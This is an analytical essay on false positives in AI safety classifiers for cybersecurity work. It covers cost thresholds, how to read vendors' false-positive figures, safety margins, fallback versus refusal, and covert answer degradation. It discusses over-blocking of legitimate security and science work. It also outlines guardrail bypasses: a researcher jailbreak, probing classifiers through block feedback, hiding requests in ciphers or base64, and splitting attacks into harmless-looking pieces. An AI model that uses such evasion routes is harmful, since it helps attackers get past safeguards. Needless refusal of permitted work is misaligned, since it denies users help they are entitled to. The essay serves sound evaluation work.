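If H equals C, the provider should block only requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. If H is 20 times C, it should block any request with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies the rule to filters for maliciously altered documents, using H-to-C ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20. It treats the ratio as a decision for whoever governs the system, rather than something researchers can measure.

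On the invented service, the blocks as a whole do more good than harm if H is more than about 53 times C. But the rule applies to each request separately, and a good total can hide many bad blocks. Suppose H is 100 times C, so the threshold is about 1%, and the 50,945 blocked requests fall into two groups:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly suspicious | 900 | 5,045 | 15.1% |
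| Slightly suspicious | 50 | 44,950 | 0.1% |

The provider would do better to block only the first group of requests and allow the second. In units of C, blocking the second group prevents only 5,000 of harm and causes 44,950. The guardrail still seems worthwhile overall because all the blocks together prevent 95,000 of harm and cause 49,995.

To apply the rule, a provider needs real probabilities, but a classifier's scores may not be accurate ones. Developers often train classifiers on data with a much higher share of harmful requests than real traffic. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability for a different base rate, provided that harmful and harmless requests each look the same in training as in use. If half the training examples were harmful but only 1 in 10,000 real requests is, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of about 0.09%, and a score of 99.9% to about 9%.

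The best argument for accepting low precision is that some harm is severe enough to outweigh many wrong blocks. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a test in which the model found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack. The model took 29 hours to break a version that lacked some protections and another 12 to break the official release. Experts supervised but gave it no ideas. An attacker with that kind of help could do enormous damage, so H is large for such requests.

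Anthropic made this argument about biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but considered the possible harm catastrophic. The alternative was to make every user wait weeks or months longer for the model. In August, a retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and the company verified that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. Many of the earlier blocks therefore probably prevented little harm.

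Severe harm can't justify unlimited blocking, though. About 1 in 199,000 of the requests that the invented guardrail allows is harmful. If preventing one harmful request were worth more than about 199,000 wrong blocks, and the guardrail couldn't sort the allowed requests any further, the service should, under the rule, block every request. A provider that relies on this argument therefore has to identify the kinds of request that could lead to severe harm.

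H also has to count only the harm that a block would prevent. Elkan warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines, which makes the comparison meaningless. H should therefore be the difference in harm between allowing the request and blocking it. If the attacker can get the same help from another model or a free tool, that difference is small.

Anthropic uses this principle in its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If the model had found the flaw before anyone else, the jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5. It aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find,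 but its safety margin also blocks many less risky requests.

H can therefore fall over time even if the request stays the same. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI predicted that powerful dual-use capabilities would spread rapidly, so a threshold that was right at launch may later be too strict. H is probably close to zero for a request only to decode base64, since free tools do that instantly. It may be much larger if the decoded text is part of an attack and the user wants help improving it. Even then, blocking may only delay an attacker who can switch to an open-weight model, although a weaker model may be less useful.

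C also varies between users. For someone asking out of curiosity, a wrong block may waste a minute. For someone investigating a break-in, it may cause security harm by giving the attacker more time inside the network. Suppose H is 1,000 and C is 1 for an ordinary user but 100 for an incident responder. The threshold is then 0.1% for the ordinary user and 9.1% for the responder, so if a request has a 2% probability of harm, the provider should block it when it comes from the ordinary user and allow it when it comes from the responder.

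These figures are invented because nobody appears to have published estimates of C or H for security work, not even for Hugging Face's July investigation. A provider would also need to know which user is the responder.

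## Reading vendors' false positive figures

A malware analyst can rarely learn from the percentages AI companies publish how often a guardrail will wrongly block her. Many are trigger rates, which include correct blocks, or reductions from an earlier version. Before relying on one, she needs to know what the company counted, what it divided by, whose traffic it used, where it set the threshold and who decided which requests were harmless.

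### Less than 5% of sessions

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". This rate counts every session in which a classifier fired at least once, so calculating it doesn't require deciding which flagged requests were harmless. Anthropic based the figure on "early data" and said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, but gave no threshold.

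A trigger rate limits how high the average false positive rate can be. If the classifiers flagged less than 5% of all sessions, and flagged harmful sessions at a higher rate than harmless ones, they must have flagged less than 5% of the harmless ones.

That ceiling applies only to the average over all users and topics. The figure combines classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. If security work made up 2% of sessions, the guardrails could interrupt all of it and the average could still be below 5%. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the newer model, says that "many queries" about cybersecurity and biology go to less capable models. This doesn't contradict the ceiling, because it covers only those two topics.

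The June figure was also soon out of date. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier meant to stop one particular way around the safeguards. Anthropic said the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. It also said the classifier flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

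Anthropic's estimate for its hidden limits on building advanced AI models, which it reversed within 48 hours, shows how unevenly a guardrail can affect customers. Anthropic estimated in the Fable 5 system card that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the interventions, the limits would have affected 30% of their requests. If they were large customers who sent 3% of the traffic, the share would have been 1%, still too far above 0.03% for them to use the overall figure in planning.

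### Two cuts of about 60%

For the next two models, the headline figures were reductions. In September, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" on average from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from Fable 5's earlier ones. The quotation comes from *Claude Fable 5.1*, Kelly's post on the blog of Waxell, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents. In November, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor in Anthropic's early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

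Two 60% cuts in a row would leave 16% of the original number (0.4 × 0.4), but only if both measure the same thing on the same kind of traffic, and these apparently don't. The September figure is for interventions per session in Claude Code, while the November figure is for blocks across Claude Code, the claude.ai chat app and Cowork, another Anthropic product. If cybersecurity blocks fell by only 40% in Claude Code and by more elsewhere, Claude Code users would be left with 24% of the original number (0.4 × 0.6).

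The starting point is also uncertain. Anthropic's system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", but the September figure is relative to what Kelly calls "the previous safeguards", which could mean the stricter ones from July. If, for example, there were 100 interventions at launch and 150 after the July update, a 60% cut from 150 would leave 60, which is only 40% below the launch level.

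The average number of interventions per session can fall without any change in the share of sessions interrupted, so it would also be a mistake to take 16% of the June figure and conclude that Fable 5.2 interrupts fewer than 0.8% of sessions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions contain four blocks each, for a total of 200. If an update prevents most of the repeat blocks and leaves 80 spread over the same 50 sessions, interventions per session fall by 60% on average, but the guardrail still interrupts 5% of sessions.

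The two cuts also do not give an absolute rate for security users. Even if the 16% were right, the same 84% drop would leave an analyst who had averaged five interventions per session on Fable 5 with 0.8 per session on Fable 5.2, and a web developer who had one in every 100 sessions with one in every 625.

If all of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity or biology, the November figures imply that about three-quarters were for cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. After the cuts, cybersecurity would still account for two-thirds of the blocks. The published percentages are rounded, so the real shares could be quite different.

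Kelly also cites two test scores that show how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its production safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. The classifiers may have triggered on many more than 5.1% of tasks, because switching to a weaker model lowers the score only on tasks that the weaker model fails and Fable would have passed. Some of the gap could also be chance.

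### What the company meant to block

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the September figure as a 60% reduction in false positives, but the sentence Kelly quotes is about interventions, which include those on harmful requests. Suppose Fable 5 made 100 interventions, of which 20 were on harmful requests and 80 were false positives. If Fable 5.1 makes 60% fewer interventions and still catches the 20 harmful requests, false positives fall from 80 to 20, a 75% reduction. If false positives instead fall by 60%, from 80 to 32, total interventions fall from 100 to 52, a 48% reduction.

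Some of the reduction came from a change of policy. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it was partly because Fable 5.1 "can now be used to discover software vulnerabilities". When a company allows something it used to block, interventions fall even if the classifier is no more accurate. Users who never look for vulnerabilities don't benefit from that part of the reduction.

The new permission also depends on the form of the data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, the finished programs that analysts often view as hex. Anthropic considers searching binaries more commonly an attacker's technique, though it accepts that some people have harmless reasons to do it. For example, an engineer checking the firmware of a device whose maker has gone out of business may have only the binary.

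Whether blocking her counts as a false positive depends on the definition. The September system card describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block vulnerability searches in binaries, so by this definition blocking her was not a false positive. In July, Anthropic had described false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked", which would include her request. As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks "a large fraction" of requests in a category it calls low-risk, which includes harmless requests to test an encryption protocol for research. Blocking such a request is a false positive under the July definition but may not be under the September one, because Anthropic set the classifier to block it. Under the September definition, a company could lower its false positive rate by deciding to block more.

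Anthropic comes closest to a false positive rate for security users in a test in the same system card. It sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to classify each session as purely defensive or not. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of the defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The card shows the rates in a chart and compares them in words. A lower rate isn't automatically better, since Sonnet 5 failed to catch some of the prohibited searches for vulnerabilities in binaries in a companion test.

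A language model used to label the sessions may make the same mistakes as the classifier, which would hide some of the false positives. Suppose the classifier blocks 100 of 1,000 harmless sessions, a rate of 10%. The labeling model wrongly decides that 80 of the 1,000 are not purely defensive, perhaps because they contain many words such as "payload", and the classifier had blocked 60 of those 80. The test then covers the other 920 sessions, of which 40 were blocked, so the measured rate is 4.3%. Having people independently label a few hundred of the sessions would reveal the problem.

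The choice of traffic could also make the rate too low. People whose work Opus 4.7 and 4.8 kept blocking may have stopped sending it, so their sessions would be underrepresented in the sample.

### Refusals measured without the classifiers

The Fable 5.1 system card also reports that, on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model refused 0% through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so neither figure is Fable 5.1's overall rate of wrong blocks. Both count only the model's own refusals and leave out blocks by classifiers, which caused nearly all the over-blocking that Saebo and colleagues recorded on closed models.

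The difference can be large. In the same table, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the harmless requests through the API. An unsigned outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sent Fable 5 harmless exam questions through Claude Code with the classifiers running, and they blocked 43 of 120, or 36%. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exams, with 15 from each of eight subjects:

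| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup, so neither the questions nor the software around the model explains the blocks. The overall 36% would have been lower with more mathematics and less biology, so it doesn't estimate the rate for any real group of users.

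The zero false positive rate for computer security is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only 15 questions, the true rate on similar ones could be as high as about 18%. Exam questions also test concepts, so they differ from the logs, code and samples that analysts paste in.

Anthropic would probably not count most of the 43 blocks as mistakes under its September definition, because it intended most biology and chemistry requests to fall back at launch. The test also covers one configuration, as stated in its opening caveat, and Anthropic has since rewritten the biology classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses.

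### Production rates for weapons classifiers

Anthropic has published absolute false positive rates for Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and prohibited content. The published rates cover only classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or chemical weapons alone, so none of them measures how often security work is wrongly blocked.

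*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports three very different figures. The prototype refused about 44% of claude.ai traffic, and an improved version with the same list of rules refused about 1.74%. A third system, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points.

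The paper's best-known safety result comes from testing the prototype. An estimated 183 active testers spent thousands of hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works on most prohibited questions in a field. A company that quoted this result beside the 0.38 figure would wrongly imply that one system had achieved both. The chemical weapons system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, but it had not faced thousands of hours of attacks by human testers.

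Sharma and colleagues call the extra refusals an increase in the false positive rate, but they do not describe checking whether the refused conversations were harmless. This shortcut is reasonable for chemical weapons, which almost nobody asks about. It would be less reliable in cybersecurity, where nobody has published the share of requests that are harmful.

The second paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that a newer system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The system ran in shadow deployment, classifying real traffic without affecting the answers. The paper compares this rate with the earlier 0.38%, which looks like a reduction of 87%.

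The older figure is a percentage of conversations and the newer one is a percentage of queries, and a conversation usually contains several queries. If each conversation had five queries and the flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 0.25% of conversations. The older figure also covers only chemical weapons and measures an increase over the model's existing refusals.

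The paper's own comparison of four systems shows a much smaller improvement:

| System | Production queries refused | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attack queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 0.009 | 27.8 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The production system's refusal rate was about a third lower than the last generation's, but higher than those of the two systems in between. The production system needs much less compute to run, and testers found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt, though that rate is based on a single jailbreak in about 198,000 queries. The systems guarded different models, so even the rates in this table may not be strictly comparable.

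The researchers also chose how often most of these classifiers would fire. They set the thresholds for the last-generation and exchange systems so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They calibrated the second stage of the cascade in the same way. The low rate on ordinary conversations was therefore fixed in advance, and the experiment measured how much protection was possible at that rate. A company can get almost any trigger rate by moving the threshold, so the rate means little without the share of harmful requests caught at the same setting.

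Sharma and colleagues used a similar method with several limits at once. They looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The limit was 5% on single WildChat questions and 5 additional percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. A single reported rate would hide that the designers set a limit ten times higher for one kind of traffic than for another.

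A two-stage system's false positive figure also depends on which stage the company reports. The production system's first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Anthropic explains that more mistakes are acceptable in the first stage because it escalates requests instead of refusing them. Reporting the first stage alone would make the system appear to flag about 110 times as much traffic as it does.

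Both papers suggest that the averages understate the false positive rate for scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Cybersecurity classifiers may well wrongly flag security users more often than average too, but these papers can't show how much more often.

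Encoded data may also have a higher false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their input classifiers learn to block ciphers, because attackers hide requests in them. This training could make a classifier more likely to block a harmless base64 string, but none of the production rates covers encoded text separately.

### OpenAI and injection filters

When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it said the safeguards "may occasionally flag legitimate activity as potential cyber misuse", as quoted by Kelly, and that this could include work with no direct connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI also expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. "Occasionally" and "more friction" don't give a rate that can be compared with another company's percentage.

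The precision figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor can't be compared with Anthropic's trigger rates. A monitor with low precision can still have a very low trigger rate, and Anthropic's "less than 5% of sessions" is compatible with almost any precision. Someone choosing between the two companies can't use these numbers to tell which one would block her less.

A prompt-injection filter's false positive rate can depend more on the test set than on the filter. The best detector in Shire and Kim's tests rarely flagged everyday harmless prompts but flagged almost half of the harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, and its supplier could truthfully report either rate. Before comparing filters' rates, a buyer therefore needs to see the test prompts, or at least a description of who wrote them and why.

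### A reporting checklist

A useful report would give the trigger rate and the false positive rate separately, both per request and per session, and break them down by user segment and data type. It would also state the sample size, the threshold and how the company decided which requests were harmless. The table below applies this checklist to Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, using the cybersecurity section of the system card and the 60% figure from the launch:

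| What to report | What Anthropic gives for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Trigger rate per request | No figure |
| Trigger rate per session | Only a change: about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |
| False positive rate per request | No figure in the text |
| False positive rate per session | A chart of how much defensive coding traffic the classifiers block |
| User segment | An average for Claude Code users, with no separate figure for groups such as malware analysts |
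| Data type | Separate tests for source code and binaries, but not for base64, hex, tokens or logs |
| Sample size | No figure in the text |
| Threshold | A "wider safety margin", with no value |
| Labeling method | A language model judged whether sessions were defensive, with no error rate for its judgments |
| Definition of a false positive | A use that the classifier is "not intended to block" |

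The card fills in more of the table than a bare percentage would, including the source of the test traffic and a definition that readers can dispute. The largest gaps are the ones that matter most to a security team, which can't look up the false positive rate for its own kind of work or data.

A vendor's entry would give enough detail if it read like this invented example: "In October, the classifier flagged 1.0% of 9,500 requests from malware analysts that contained base64 and had been judged harmless by two experts. At the same threshold, it caught 95% of harmful test requests." With 9,500 independent requests, the margin of error on the 1% rate is about 0.2 percentage points. With 500, it would be about 0.9 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to almost 2%.

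The entry gives the detection rate instead of the threshold because readers outside the company can't interpret a raw threshold. A score of 0.7 from one classifier may indicate more suspicion than a score of 0.9 from another. Readers can, however, compare the false positive rates of two systems that both catch 95% of the same harmful requests.

A company can count blocks in its own logs, without waiting for its provider to fill in the table, if they arrive with a stop reason and a policy category. If its staff send almost no harmful requests, nearly every block is wrong, and its trigger rate is a good estimate of its false positive rate. This doesn't work for a company that passes on requests from the public, since some of those may be harmful.

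### Reasons for withholding detail

Some of these details could help attackers, so providers have a legitimate reason to keep them private. Anthropic made a related argument in June, when it said that users can probe a visible guardrail to learn what gets through. It also assumes in its own tests that such feedback is useful to attackers. In one, an automated attacker can call the model 400 times, is told each time whether the classifier blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A list of the subjects on which a classifier most often misses harmful requests would save a real attacker much of that effort.

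The argument is weaker for false positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues published the design of their production system, how they trained the probe, and the weights that combine the probe's score with the second classifier's (0.55 and 0.45). Anthropic also publishes detailed lists of the security tasks it does and doesn't intend to block. Knowing what share of malware analysts' requests the classifier wrongly blocks would add little to what is already public.

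False positive rates by data type need more care. A very low rate on harmless base64 could mean that the classifier can't read base64, which an attacker might exploit by hiding requests there, or that it decodes the text and judges it well. The attacker would have to test which explanation was right, and could run that test without any published figure.

In the system card, Anthropic says it graded its sample of vulnerability-finding traffic with a method that preserves users' privacy. Publishing a rate for a very small segment could compromise that privacy by revealing what a few identifiable customers were doing. A provider can avoid this by publishing rates only for segments above a minimum size, which reliable estimates require anyway.

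Published rates also go out of date whenever the company retrains a classifier, as Fable 5's launch figure did within weeks. That is a reason to put a date and a classifier version beside each rate. Retraining also makes reductions such as "60% fewer" particularly unhelpful on their own, because a reader has to find and trust every earlier figure to work out the current rate.

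## Setting the threshold and the response to a flag

A company that puts a classifier in front of its model has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier flags it, and what the user gets instead of a normal answer. Anthropic has explained both choices for Fable 5 in unusual detail, much of it after a US government order led it to withdraw the model for nearly three weeks.

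### The four categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing, improving or debugging malware; disguising code to get past antivirus software; tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; guessing or stealing passwords | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
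| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Log analysis; debugging; incident response; malware reverse engineering | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than they help defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of evading detection, so a classifier that followed this policy perfectly would still block some legitimate work.

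With encoded data, the category depends on what the user wants done. Decoding a script that an intruder left behind is malware reverse engineering, which is benign, while encoding a script to evade antivirus software is prohibited. Both conversations may contain the same base64 string. Similarly, an engineer may ask a model to delete customers' names from a log before sending it to a supplier, and a classifier could mistake this legitimate request for an attempt to destroy evidence.

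The choice of categories also favors some people over others. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 5* that allowing vulnerability searches in source code but not in compiled binaries benefits those who share only their binaries.

### Malware analysis in July and October

In July, Anthropic wrote that it did not intend the classifiers to block benign uses and that any such blocks were probably false positives. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned users of its general models that the classifiers may interrupt "malware analysis or exploit validation".

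The new wording may not reflect a new policy. The July categories were for Fable 5, while the October warning covers all the general models. Malware analysis is also broader than reverse engineering and can include altering a sample to run in a test environment, which comes close to the prohibited modification of malware. Anthropic may simply have been warning people about false positives it already expected.

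Two details suggest that more has changed. Anthropic now mentions malware analysis alongside exploit validation, which is close to the exploit development it intends to block. It also tells blocked professionals to apply for verified access, which would be an odd remedy for a simple classifier mistake.

If Anthropic still means to allow malware reverse engineering, each block on it is an error to fix. If it doesn't, the classifier is working as intended, and the block isn't a false positive by the definition Anthropic used in September. Either way, an analyst who works with malware samples every day should plan on needing verified access. Someone who mostly sorts security alerts has less reason to, because in October Anthropic still listed that work as open to everyone.

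### How the safety margin works

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and the provider wants to block everything that deserves a score of 0.6 or more. If the provider sets the threshold at 0.6, a harmful request that deserves 0.6 will get through if the classifier underrates it even slightly. If it sets the threshold at 0.4, the classifier can underrate a harmful request by up to 0.2 and still block it. But this safety margin also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

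The margin also helps against jailbreaks. If an attacker rewords a request so that its score drops from 0.65 to 0.5, a threshold of 0.4 still catches it. Anthropic says many jailbreaks are too narrow to get past the margin and reach the behavior it most wants to block.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

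More capable models get a wider margin because mistakes matter more on them. In one of Anthropic's tests, models with their safeguards off tried to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with looser guardrails, succeeded in 221, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 245. Anthropic cited increased capability when it gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin than Opus 5.

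Some evidence suggests that a provider can block less without missing many more harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's while blocking significantly less defensive coding. But the company had also revised its policy and classifiers, so the margin may not explain the difference. The comparison also used a collection of example requests, whereas the margin is partly meant to guard against attackers who keep changing their approach.

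### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its guardrails and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

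Anthropic considered the guardrail failure fairly harmless because the technique had unlocked only the kind of routine defensive work that the safety margin blocks as a precaution. It reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, working closely with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next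 day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

The 99% is a detection rate for one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier stops other attacks. Most of the technical account also comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the breach. If the account is right, the new classifier blocked more harmless work to withhold help that weaker models already provided. Under the cost rule, those blocks are hard to justify by the attacks they prevent, and they make more sense as a way to get the model back on the market. A company setting a threshold also has to consider what a government might do after a publicized failure, and that can push the threshold well below the level that the danger of the requests would justify.

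### Refusal or fallback

When a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. Developers who use Fable 5 can choose either, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience" than a refusal from Fable.

Independent tests suggest that the choice between refusal and fallback makes little difference to the average user but a very large one to specialists in flagged subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index with fallback on, and 74.92% when blocked questions were counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the same change lowered its score by almost 38 percentage points.

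Fallback also limits what an attacker gains. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of cyberattack skills, so on most interfaces Opus 4.8 would have answered. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help on such tasks than Opus 4.8 does. The attacker still gets Opus 4.8's help, so a fallback prevents less harm than a refusal. But it also disrupts a legitimate user's work less, which makes a low threshold easier to defend.

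A developer may still prefer a refusal when a weaker model's answer could be dangerous. For example, a program might send hundreds of files to the model overnight and record which ones are malicious. A person can review the refused files in the morning, but may never check a file that the weaker model wrongly cleared.

### Human review

A human reviewer can consider details that a classifier handles badly, such as whether a string of commands comes from the user or from a log she is investigating. But people are too slow to check every flag before the model answers. For the invented service, with about 51,000 flags in 10 million requests, one reviewer spending five minutes on each flag would need more than 500 working days.

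Providers therefore mostly use human review after the automatic response. Anthropic's program for verified security professionals requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. It says it logs all human access to this data and won't train new models on it.

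Reviewing flags afterward can improve the classifier and prevent unfair account restrictions, but it comes too late to help an analyst who lost an hour during an attack. It may also expose sensitive material, because intrusion logs can contain stolen passwords and customer data that a company may not want the provider's staff to read. Even a careful reviewer often can't tell from a conversation whether someone has permission to test a system.

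### Silent degradation

A provider can also deliberately give the user a worse answer without telling her. Fable 5 launched with this response for one subject, the development of leading AI models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's examples of the affected work, which include designing AI chips and building systems that train large models across many computers. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted by thezvi, the methods included changing the user's prompt and altering the model's internal activity.

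Anthropic reversed this policy within two days, replacing the hidden response with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 and, through the API, a stated reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement that Anthropic had hidden the guardrails so it could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

The reasoning is plausible, because a guardrail that is harder to probe needs a smaller safety margin. But Anthropic published no false positive rate for the hidden guardrails, and outsiders had little chance of measuring one. A user who received a weakened answer had nothing to report, so Anthropic would have received few complaints about false positives.

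Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic had every right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, however frustrating, but objects to the hidden ones. The distinction also makes sense for security work. An analyst who sees a block can try another tool, but if she receives a deliberately vague account of a malware sample, she may conclude that the sample does very little. Anthropic never used hidden degradation for cybersecurity on Fable 5, and the risk of misleading analysts is a good reason not to start.

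### Five properties of a request

Anthropic's categories sort requests mainly by activity. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) instead rates each request on five properties and lets the provider decide which combinations to allow. Most of the researchers worked at Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills.

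They ignore the user's stated purpose. In one of their examples, three leading models agreed to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and clear the activity logs. The models refused the same actions when the request began by stating a malicious purpose, which a real attacker would leave out.

Suppose an analyst finds a suspicious script on a colleague's laptop, with most of it in base64, and asks a model to decode it and explain what it does. Linder and colleagues don't rate this request, but their definitions suggest ratings like these:

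| Property | Meaning | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user were an attacker | Low |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer would show | Practitioner, or about 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Moderate or significant |
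| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Quite common |

The paper gives three example policies, from permissive to very strict. All three allow a request with these ratings if its defensive benefit is significant. The researchers rated the defensive benefit as significant for a similar task, searching a network log for signs of an intrusion.

It is unclear whether the strictest policy allows a request whose benefit is only moderate because the answer concerns a single script. The researchers describe the policy as allowing low-risk requests with at least moderate benefit, but in one of their tables it refuses a request rated low-risk and moderate-benefit. A provider would have to settle this before using the policy, since many decoding requests concern one file.

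Now suppose the user asks the model to change the script so that antivirus software no longer detects it. The model would be contributing meaningfully to an attack, with higher risk and perhaps negligible defensive benefit. All three policies refuse a request that combines a meaningful contribution, high risk, expert complexity, negligible benefit and low frequency. A filter that reacts only to encoding would treat this request like the earlier one, because the base64 is the same.

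The framework's main weakness is that people have to assign the ratings. The experts in Linder and colleagues' study disagreed about whether one task, extracting data from a Windows password database, needed apprentice or practitioner skills. The researchers call the frequency ratings "highly subjective" and recommend basing them on real data. A provider would need to train a classifier to copy these judgments, and the classifier would probably copy the disagreements too.

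An attacker could also split an attack into small requests that each look harmless. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges this and argues that providers need other controls to analyze many requests together. Ignoring stated purpose has another drawback, because a penetration tester with written permission gets the same rating as a criminal. The researchers suggest letting verified users do more. They don't measure how many legitimate requests any of their policies would block in practice, so the framework is better evidence of what a provider should consider than of how much over-blocking it would prevent.

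### Decoding before judging

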